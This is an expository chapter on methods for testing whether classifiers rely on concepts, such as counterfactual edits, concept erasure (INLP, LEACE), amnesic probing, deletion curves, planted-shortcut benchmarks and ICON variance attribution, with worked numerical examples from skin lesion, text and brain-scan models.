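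Generative models can make the edits when people can't make them by hand. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random code and a set of labels into a picture, and generated pairs of pictures with the same code but different values of the concept. On the bars, the estimated effects were 0.02, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.44, close to the true values in the table. A second version, which started from a real picture, inferred its code and regenerated it with the other colour, gave estimates of 0.00, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.04. From the last estimate, an auditor would have concluded that the network hardly used colour, although the true effect was 0.39.

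The generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so it may also learn to associate rulers with melanomas and change the lesion when it is used to change the ruler. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check is a clear warning, but a generator can pass both and still change the lesion along with the ruler.

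### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

People can make edits that no program can make reliably. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed and the rest stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. The originals and rewrites totalled 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars.

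The researchers then trained the language model BERT to predict the star rating. The table shows the average changes in people's ratings and in BERT's predictions when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT's predictions depend on all four aspects, in the same order of importance as people's ratings. Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, although service has an almost 50% larger effect on BERT's predictions than on people's ratings. The comparison shows how many stars good service adds to the network's predicted rating, which a probe can't measure.

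Reversing a concept and removing it can have different effects. Changing negative comments about food to positive ones raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, while deleting them raised it by 1.00. A report of an effect should therefore state the concept's value before and after the change.

In 99% of cases, a majority of the labellers agreed that the edited aspect had its intended value. But the workers often had to rewrite much of the text, and the labels cover only four aspects. A worker who replaces a rude waiter with a friendly one may also make the review shorter, warmer or better written. Klein's similar edits, which tested a probe's score instead of the network's output, raised the same concern.

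CEBaB is also a benchmark for methods that estimate these effects without edited reviews. Each method predicts how BERT's output will change when an aspect changes, and the researchers compare that prediction with the actual change on the edited review. Their baseline finds a different, unedited review with the desired combination of aspects and uses BERT's output on it as the prediction. This beat almost every explanation method, including an adapted version of TCAV. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because it uses the aspect's new value, which TCAV isn't given. Still, an auditor with plenty of labelled examples should try this kind of matching before anything more elaborate.

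### Removing a direction from the activations

When nobody can edit the input, the tester can edit the activations. The simplest method is projection, which removes the part of an activation vector h that lies along the concept's direction v. If v has length 1,

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

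Suppose two networks compute the same activations, but one multiplies them by (0.8, −0.6) to get its output and the other multiplies them by (1, 0).

| Output weights | Output before removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

A probe on this layer would have the same AUC in both networks because their activations are identical, but only the second network's output depends on v. The first network's weights are perpendicular to v, so removing any amount of v leaves its output unchanged.

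For a linear output with weights w, the drop is (v · h)(w · v), here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. This is the amount removed, v · h, times the directional derivative from TCAV, w · v, so the two tests agree when everything after the layer is linear but may disagree otherwise.

Projection sets v · h to zero, which may not correspond to the absence of the concept. Suppose v · h is about 2 in photographs with a ruler and about 1 in those without, so that zero is outside the normal range. Lowering v · h from 2 to 1 gives h′ = (1.4, 0.2), and the second network's output falls to 1.4, compared with 0.8 after projection. The effect of the ruler is then 0.6, half the effect measured with projection.

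### Removing every linear trace

One projection often leaves the concept readable from other directions, as it did for gender in BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the procedure, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier's weights have nothing left to read.
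3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Before removal, a linear classifier separated male-associated words from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%. But a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so most of the information remained in a non-linear form.

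Each round also removes information unrelated to the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares the 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the relationships between other words less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. They proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activations. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing a predictor's outputs for a class with their average can't raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its output at the class mean. If the classes share a mean, the average is the same for every class, so a constant guess does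 at least as well as the predictor.

Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In the earlier example, a ruler raises activation r by 1, while brightness moves r and u equally. Projecting along the difference of means sets r to its overall average in every photograph, which also removes the brightness information from r. LEACE instead replaces r with 0.91u, with both measured from their averages, so r still follows brightness. With equal numbers of photographs with and without rulers, the mean squared change is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.35 for the simple projection. If a network uses r only to judge brightness, the simple projection would change its output, and a tester could wrongly attribute that change to the ruler.

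*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a direction's AUC can differ from 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean. Suppose that after erasure every photograph without a ruler scores 0 along some direction, while three-quarters of those with a ruler score 1 and the rest score −3. Both means are 0, so a logistic probe would give this direction no weight. But if the direction is used directly as a score, it ranks the photograph with a ruler higher in three-quarters of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.75.

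### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. If accuracy falls, the property may matter to the prediction.

Word accuracy before removal was 94%. Accuracy might also fall because the edit damaged the activations in general, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. If random removal lowers accuracy as much, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.

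| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
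| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest result is that removing phrase boundaries did not reduce word accuracy at all, even though a probe could detect them far better than chance. There is also good evidence that BERT relies on part of speech, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker. Removing them lowered word accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. INLP had deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which would badly damage almost any model.

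In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with those words masked, as in BERT's training. Word accuracy started at 58%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a masked word. The test covers only what happens after the last layer, so earlier layers may also use them.

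Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, based on a rank correlation of about 0.09 (p = 0.87) across six properties. Six is too few to support a general claim, because only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare properties, because always guessing the most common answer scores 86% for named entities and 11% for grammatical relations. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that guess gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. That could still be chance, and the drops partly reflect how many directions INLP removed. The result for phrase boundaries is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that a property that a probe can read can be unnecessary.

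A second control checks whether the procedure removed more than the property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to between 93% and 97% for five properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. The retrained layer has an advantage, because adding the labels to the original model raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

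### When removal damages the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP can make a network appear to rely on a concept it doesn't use, because of how the probe is trained. They proved that a probe trained for the widest gap between two groups can put weight on features of the main task even when the concept's own features separate the groups perfectly. This happens when the task features also separate the examples closest to the boundary.

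Four photographs are enough to show it. Let c record the ruler and t the irregularity of the border, and let the network's output be t, so that it ignores the ruler. Photographs with a ruler have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of c identifies the ruler every time, but a boundary based on c alone leaves a gap of only 1 on each side. Giving c and t equal weight widens it to 1.41, so a support vector machine chooses that direction. Removing it has these effects:

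| Activations (c, t) | Ruler | Output before | Activations after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, −1) | yes | −1 | (2, −2) | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | no | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | no | 1 | (−2, 2) | 2 |

The output after removal is (t − c)/2, which depends on the ruler. The second and third photographs had the same output before removal and now have different outputs. The edit was meant to remove the ruler's influence but introduced it instead, and a tester who saw the outputs change would wrongly conclude that the original network had used the ruler.

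Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would detect this. The first removes a random direction, which would look harmless because a random direction in a layer with hundreds of activations would barely affect t. The second would also miss it, because if the ruler label is +1 or −1, adding it to the new output restores the original value in all four cases.

Kumar and colleagues found the problem in practice on four datasets, three of real text and one synthetic. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Regardless of the correlation's strength, INLP turned a classifier that did not use the concept into one that either used it or was less accurate. They also proved that repeated projection can eventually shrink the activations to zero. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes an alternative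 that follows the gradients of a non-linear probe and avoids this shrinkage.

Part of the criticism applies to INLP more than to removal in general. In the four photographs, the groups' means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the difference of means involves only c. Removing that direction (mean projection) or using LEACE would leave the output unchanged. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that both methods also improve on INLP in real models. Removing random directions did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE. Accuracy also recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP when the researchers gave back the correct labels.

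Methods based on means still make the diagnosis worse when rulers usually accompany irregular borders, because they also remove information about the borders. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, which hides the concept from linear predictors while preserving the activations' covariance with the task label. A more basic remedy is to fit the direction on examples in which the concept and the task label are unrelated.

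### When removal misses the concept

An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Version C of the skin classifier relies on rulers, but white and black rulers move its activation r in opposite directions. If both colours are equally common, the mean of r is 0 with and without a ruler. Because the means are already equal, LEACE changes nothing and the output stays the same, even though the ruler determines some of the diagnoses.

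Later layers can also rebuild a concept from information the edit left behind. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. This blocks more of the paths through which the concept could affect the output, but the extra edits could also change something other than the concept.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a general trade-off, in which a more powerful edit removes more of the concept but may cause more collateral damage. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues (2024) propose measuring an edit's completeness, which is how fully it changes the target concept, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity.) They use separate validation probes to measure the concepts before and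 after the edit.

Suppose a validation probe gives an irregular border a probability of 0.7 before the ruler is removed and 0.5 afterwards. The shift is 0.2. The largest possible shift from 0.7 is to 0, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. Canby and colleagues combine the two measures into one, reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

With a completeness of 0.9, reliability is 0.80. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. Researchers have since used these measures to compare edits in larger language models, as in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026).

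These scores make it easier to interpret a null result. If the output doesn't change after an edit with a completeness of 0.95, the network probably does not need that representation of the concept. An unchanged output at 0.3 is only weak evidence, because the edit left much of the concept in place. The scores can mislead if a validation probe also responds to something other than its concept. For example, a "border" probe that partly detects rulers will indicate damage to the border when the edit has removed only the ruler.

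### Deletion and insertion curves

In a concept bottleneck model, the tester can remove whole concepts from the layer that feeds the label predictor. Alshami and colleagues first rank each concept by its utility, which is the average size of the change in the correct class's score when they set that concept to zero. They then set the concepts to zero one after another, starting with the most useful, and plot task accuracy at each step. The deletion AUC is the area under this curve. For the insertion AUC, they start with every concept at zero and restore them in the same order.

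Suppose a model has four concepts, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% as they are removed one at a time. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values gives 60%, 30%, 15% and 10%, and the mean of these is the deletion AUC, 0.29. A model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, 70%, 50% and 10% would have a deletion AUC of 0.60. Both models could have a concept AUC of 0.95. Unlike a concept AUC of 0.5, a deletion AUC of 0.5 does not indicate guessing.

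On CUB, the deletion AUC was 0.097 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.465 for a concept embedding model (CEM), although their task accuracies were similar, at 70% and 73%. The standard model's accuracy collapsed after it lost a few concepts, while the CEM kept working through many more deletions. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the CEM spreads information relevant to the label over many concepts. On their other two datasets, the CEM's deletion AUCs were 0.502 and 0.417, and no other model exceeded 0.191.

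A low deletion AUC can also mean that the model is inaccurate. The models with yes-or-no concepts had deletion AUCs of about 0.01 on PartImageNet, but they classified only 9–10% of the pictures correctly to begin with. Dividing the AUC by the starting accuracy allows a fairer comparison. On CUB, this gives about 0.14 for the standard model and 0.64 for the CEM.

The insertion AUCs on CUB were 0.742 for the standard model and 0.708 for the CEM. The standard model's AUC is higher than its ordinary accuracy of 70%, so it must sometimes do better with only some of its concepts than with all of them. This is probably because Alshami and colleagues rank the concepts separately for each true class, so restoring the most useful ones first gives the label predictor information about the correct class.

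Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They studied directions that algorithms discover without concept labels, but their two objections apply more widely. One is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a score to zero may leave part of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. In a bottleneck model, zero can mean "absent", mean "undecided" or have no fixed meaning, depending on whether the layer holds yes-or-no values, raw scores or vectors. The gap between the standard model and the CEM may partly reflect this difference in what zero means.

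Their other objection is that the edited activations may be unlike any that a real input produces. The network can behave erratically on such activations because training never shaped its behaviour there. For example, if ten concepts always occur together with an eleventh, setting only the ten to zero creates a combination that no real input produces. The model's output may then reveal little about how it handles ordinary pictures. Blurring parts of a bird, as Saralajew and colleagues did, carries the same risk at the pixel level.

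Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), that tests an explanation without editing anything. It multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the network's output for every class. They checked it by gradually corrupting a perfect explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the class probabilities was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the directions were random too. Two earlier measures did not change when the importances were random. Among seven existing methods for discovering concepts, the best had an error of 0.195 on an object-recognition task.

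This check did not include any deletion tests, so the case against them is theoretical. SURF also applies only to a network's final linear layer, and because it uses only real inputs, it can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every photograph with a ruler also has a skin marking, an explanation based on the ruler reproduces the output as well as one based on the marking. Telling them apart requires finding or making a photograph with only one of the two.

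## Testing the methods on networks with planted shortcuts

In an ordinary network nobody knows which concepts the output depends on, so a tester can't tell a correct result from a merely plausible one. Researchers get round this by planting a shortcut in the training data. Kim and colleagues' captioned cabs were an early version, and Nicolson and colleagues' Elements dataset set the rules of the task in advance for the same reason. A full test of a method runs like this:

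1. Insert an artefact, such as a timestamp, into a fixed share of one class's training photographs.
2. Train a network on them, then train others with different shares, including zero.
3. Measure how much each network relies on the artefact by adding it to new photographs or removing it.
4. Apply the concept test to every network with the same auditing dataset. The score should rise with the measured reliance.
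5. Apply the concept test to one network with several auditing datasets, in which the artefact is more or less strongly correlated with the class. The score should stay the same.

Step 5 identifies scores that reflect the auditing dataset instead of the network. The "ruler" probe that read only the diagnosis would fail this step, because its AUC of 0.90 came entirely from the link between rulers and melanomas.

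Step 3 matters because a network may ignore an artefact that was in its training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took pictures that a network had not assigned to the class paired with the artefact in training, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any artefact and class. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) instead counts a network as having learned a shortcut only if it does significantly better on recordings that contain the shortcut than on clean ones. That comparison can miss reliance on the shortcut in a network that is already nearly perfect on clean recordings, since its accuracy has little room to rise.

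### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of ten kinds of scene. In one experiment, they trained ten scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training photographs, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and nowhere else, so the dog was enough to identify the scene. Dogs appeared in two kinds of scene for the second classifier, and so on up to all ten kinds for the tenth, where the presence of a dog didn't help identify the scene.

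They measured reliance by removing the dog from the bamboo forest images. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points in the networks trained with dogs in up to six kinds of scene, and changed by at most 2 points in the other four. TCAV's score for "dog" followed these drops more closely than any of the saliency methods they compared. The ten networks fall into two groups, so the result mostly shows that TCAV could separate networks that used the dog from those that hardly did.

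The test was also fairly easy. The pictures that defined "dog" came from a collection in which every object appeared in every kind of scene, so the CAV was unlikely to encode a particular scene along with the dog. An auditor working with hospital photographs rarely has examples so evenly balanced across backgrounds.

### Known answers for single pictures

*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, which replaces the derivative with a fixed-size step along the CAV, provides two datasets with a known sensitivity for each picture. One has small pictures of clothes with new textures. In training, T-shirts have spirals and other shirts have zigzags. Blending a T-shirt's texture 10% of the way towards zigzags and rerunning the network shows how much that picture's prediction depends on texture. The other dataset has microscope images of lymph nodes, with higher contrast wherever the tissue is cancerous.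 For these images, the researchers measured sensitivity by changing the contrast by 3%.

They then checked how often each method correctly picked the more sensitive of two pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the lymph nodes, at an early layer, the fixed step was right 92% of the time and TCAV's derivative 45%. The gap was smaller at three deeper layers, where the fixed step scored 83–91% and the derivative 68–70%. On the clothes, the figures were 64% and 53%. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures, so no single direction could represent it well.

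The researchers also checked for false positives on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, such as texture for "great white shark" and colour for "apron". TCAV's t-test found a significant effect at every layer they tried. Their replacement test shuffles the labels of the concept examples, refits the CAV many times, and checks whether the real score is larger than the shuffled ones. It found no significant effects after correction for multiple tests.

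Most of the improvement came from the new significance test. For sharks, before correction, switching from the t-test to shuffling lowered the share of significant results from 93% to 13% with the fixed step, and from 100% to 60% with TCAV's derivative. But nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores colour when it recognises aprons. As with probes, shuffling also can't detect that a "ruler" direction points partly towards melanoma.

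### Shortcuts the tester did not think of

Adebayo and colleagues planted three artefacts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it did not flag them in normal networks. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it.

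When the tests covered only concepts other than the artefact, such as clinical signs, a network that relied on the artefact had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of a normal network. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor would have had no warning of the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For networks that relied on an artefact, people who knew about possible artefacts gave a median rating of 2 if they saw TCAV results and 4 if they saw only predictions. People who did not know about possible artefacts gave median ratings of 3 with TCAV results and 4 with only predictions, and the researchers concluded that no method led this group to reject the faulty networks conclusively.

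A more recent test is less favourable to TCAV. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, and trained a classifier at each of 11 rates. The more a classifier depends on the block, the less it should depend on real concepts such as a smile. The average size of TCAV's scores for real concepts was not significantly correlated with the block's effect on accuracy (0.27 for celebrity faces and −0.42 for everyday scenes). The researchers' own method, which hides the part of the picture showing the concept and measures how the output changes, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82.

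Yang and Kim tested TCAV on the planted object itself, while Tokas and colleagues measured whether the scores of everything else shrank, so the two results don't contradict each other. TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, so its scores need not shrink when a concept's influence weakens. This probably explains part of the failure.

### Dividing a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues tested their method, independent canonical concepts (ICON), by varying the correlations in the auditing dataset while keeping the network fixed, which none of these benchmarks did. Unlike probes and CAVs, which deal with one concept at a time, ICON takes all the labelled concepts and the outcome together and estimates what share of the variation in a layer's activations belongs to each.

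Put the concepts and the outcome in a table C′, with one row per photograph and one column per concept, and the layer's activations in a table H. Scale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ICON first applies partial least squares, which looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, C′v), with u and v of length 1.

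The result is a pair, h̃ = Hu and c̃ = C′v. For example, c̃ might be 0.8 × melanoma + 0.6 × ruler. The procedure then subtracts from H whatever h̃ explains and from C′ whatever c̃ explains, and computes another pair from what remains. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.

Each pair usually mixes several concepts, so ICON has to divide the credit. It ranks the concepts in pair i by their squared weights in v, then adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts h̃ᵢ. Each concept gets credit only for the extra variance it explains after the concepts ranked above it. Over all pairs, the share of concept k is

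share_k = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSS_ik / Var(H),

where ΔSS_ik is that extra variance, γᵢ lists how much each activation changes per unit of h̃ᵢ, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance. The shares of the concepts, the share of the outcome and an unexplained share add up to 1.

### Two correlated concepts

The simplest case is a layer with one activation, the cancer score, scaled to a variance of 1. This layer has only one pair, and the concept that correlates more strongly with the score goes first. Suppose "ruler" and "melanoma" have a correlation of 0.6 in the auditing dataset.

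One network does not use rulers. Its score has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma and therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with rulers. The variance calculation starts with melanoma, which explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the score's variance. Rulers explain none of the remaining variance, so their share is 0.

Another network's score gives equal weight to the ruler and the irregularity of the border. Suppose they are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with melanoma. The score's correlation is then 1.2/√2 = 0.85 with melanoma and 1/√2 = 0.71 with the ruler. If we again enter melanoma first, it explains 0.72 of the score's variance. Melanoma and the ruler together explain 0.78, so the ruler is credited with only 0.06, although half of the variance comes from rulers.

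ICON's ranking is one of several ways to handle variance that two concepts have in common. The table compares the shares for melanoma and the ruler under four rules.

| What happens to shared variance | Network that ignores rulers | Network that uses rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts get all of it | 0.64 and 0.23 | 0.72 and 0.50 |
| Neither concept gets it | 0.41 and 0 | 0.28 and 0.06 |
| Each concept gets half | 0.52 and 0.12 | 0.50 and 0.28 |
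| The stronger concept gets it (ICON) | 0.64 and 0 | 0.72 and 0.06 |

The correct shares for the ruler are 0 and 0.50, and no rule gives both. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss discuss the same problem for engineering models with correlated inputs in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), and prefer to split the shared part equally. Rane and colleagues give the shared part to the stronger concept, which they call a convention, because they want few false alarms when screening many concepts.

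The convention can make ICON understate a real shortcut, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the label. A better auditing dataset largely solves the problem. If rulers are unrelated to melanoma in the auditing photographs, the ruler has the stronger correlation with the score of the network that uses it, so it goes first and gets the correct share of 0.50.

The ranking can also be unstable. If two concepts correlate at 0.71 and 0.70 with the score and at 0.6 with each other, ICON gives them shares of 0.50 and 0.12. A slightly different sample of photographs could reverse those shares.

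### Simulated brains

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple pictures from a known set of causes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the pictures. Most of the other 85 influenced nothing, but 60 were correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true share of a layer's variance by changing that concept in the simulation.

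The test compared ICON with seven other methods, using 500 pictures and 30 concepts for each network. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage came largely from ignoring irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for the irrelevant concept rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2.

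ICON also needed fewer examples. Its error levelled off at about 250 pictures. The next-best method, which attributes to each concept only the variance that no other concept can explain, needed about 5,000 to match ICON's error one layer before the output. When the number of concepts rose from 5 to 100, ICON's error at that layer stayed at about 0.20, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

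The comparison somewhat favours ICON over probes and CAVs because ICON's scores, like the correct answers, are shares of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error of probes and CAVs comes from their scores being on a different scale.

A concept can also account for much of a layer's variance while having little effect on the output. Thirteen of the 15 real concepts affected the pictures but had nothing to do with the label. They accounted for 72–84% of the true variance two layers before the output, 32–46% one layer before it, and only 1–2% at the output. A method that described a hidden layer perfectly could therefore still attribute most of its variance to concepts that barely affect the prediction. The shares at the output are the most relevant to reliance, and ICON did no better there than the best alternative. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept's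 share from layer to layer, because the share of a concept that the network encodes but doesn't use should shrink before the output.

### A microscope the network never saw

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues used the skin photographs in ISIC 2019. They removed the 795 that already showed the edge of a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma photographs. They trained a VGG-16 network on each version. The artificial lens contributed 0.2 percentage points to accuracy when it was in 10% of the melanoma photographs, and 7.0 when it was in 90%.

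They audited all ten networks on the same photographs, in which 10% of the melanomas had the lens. At the output, the lens's share of the variance that ICON could explain rose from about 0% to 43%, as it should. The correlation between lens and melanoma in these photographs was only 0.30, so ICON had little shared variance to misallocate.

Next, they kept the clean network fixed and raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the auditing dataset from 0.30 to 0.94. This network had been trained on images without the lens. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total over all nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. The scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated.

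The same thing happened with two artefacts. Rane and colleagues took the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas and tested it on auditing photographs, adding a timestamp to some of those that had a lens. The timestamp had appeared in no training set. As the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the probe's score rose again, while ICON's share for the timestamp stayed below 1%. TCAV's ordinary score varied between 0.5% and 11%, and a version based on the difference of means stayed near 9%.

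These tests treat the correct score as zero because the artefact was absent from training, which is reasonable but not certain. A lens puts a dark ring around the lesion, and a network that has learned something about naturally dark corners might respond to it. Adding the lens to clean photographs and counting changed diagnoses, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their artefacts, would show whether the network does.

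### Binge drinking and sex

Nobody knows the correct shares for real brain scans, so Rane and colleagues looked for other evidence. They trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, using MRI scans of middle-aged and older people from the UK Biobank. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was accounted for, drinking explained almost none of the remaining variance. The probe also ranked sex highly, but gave sizeable scores to drinking and to several health measures, such as body mass index.

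Men were more likely to be binge drinkers in these data, with a correlation of about 0.23 between sex and binge drinking. If both sexes and both drinking groups are equally common, guessing from sex alone is right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time, and the network did no better than that.

Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on a sample of the same size, about 6,000 people, in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two-thirds of the margin over guessing had disappeared. The remaining 3.3 points may reflect a faint sign of drinking in the brain or some other property correlated with drinking.

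Retraining is a useful check, but it produces a different network from the one being audited, as Yang and Kim point out about retraining in general. The drop shows that the data contain little besides sex that predicts drinking, but it is indirect evidence about what the original network had learned. A network with a different design also reached about 61% and had a similar share for sex (46%), which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data.

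### Two checks on a brain-age network

The other network estimated age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Doctors hope to use the gap between estimated and real age as a sign of disease. This would fail if the estimate depended on scanner settings or income. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age, less than 1% to the other concepts it reported, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe's highest score after age was for employment status. Older people are more often retired, so any good estimate of age also predicts employment.

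Rane and colleagues took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and tested them in two ways. For the resampling check, they selected a group of participants in which a concept was no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on that group with its error on a matched group that kept the correlation. For example, if the network used income as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the resampled group.

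The other check was a conditional independence test, which looks for a link between the estimate and a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. They used the generalised covariance measure from Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*:

1. Predict the network's estimate from the control variables, and keep the error eᵢ for each person.
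2. Predict the concept from the same control variables, and keep the error dᵢ.
3. Test whether the products eᵢdᵢ average to zero.

For a single numerical concept, the test statistic is √n × mean(eᵢdᵢ) / sd(eᵢdᵢ), where n is the number of people. If, among people of the same age, those who are employed more often also get lower age estimates, the average product is negative and the test detects a link.

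| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | P-value, independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 1 | – | not possible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol frequency | 3 | – | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
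| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | not possible | 0.15 |

With eight tests, the threshold for significance was 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and only ICON's top three concepts passed. Neither check supported the three concepts that only the probe ranked highly, though only one of the checks could be run on employment status because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

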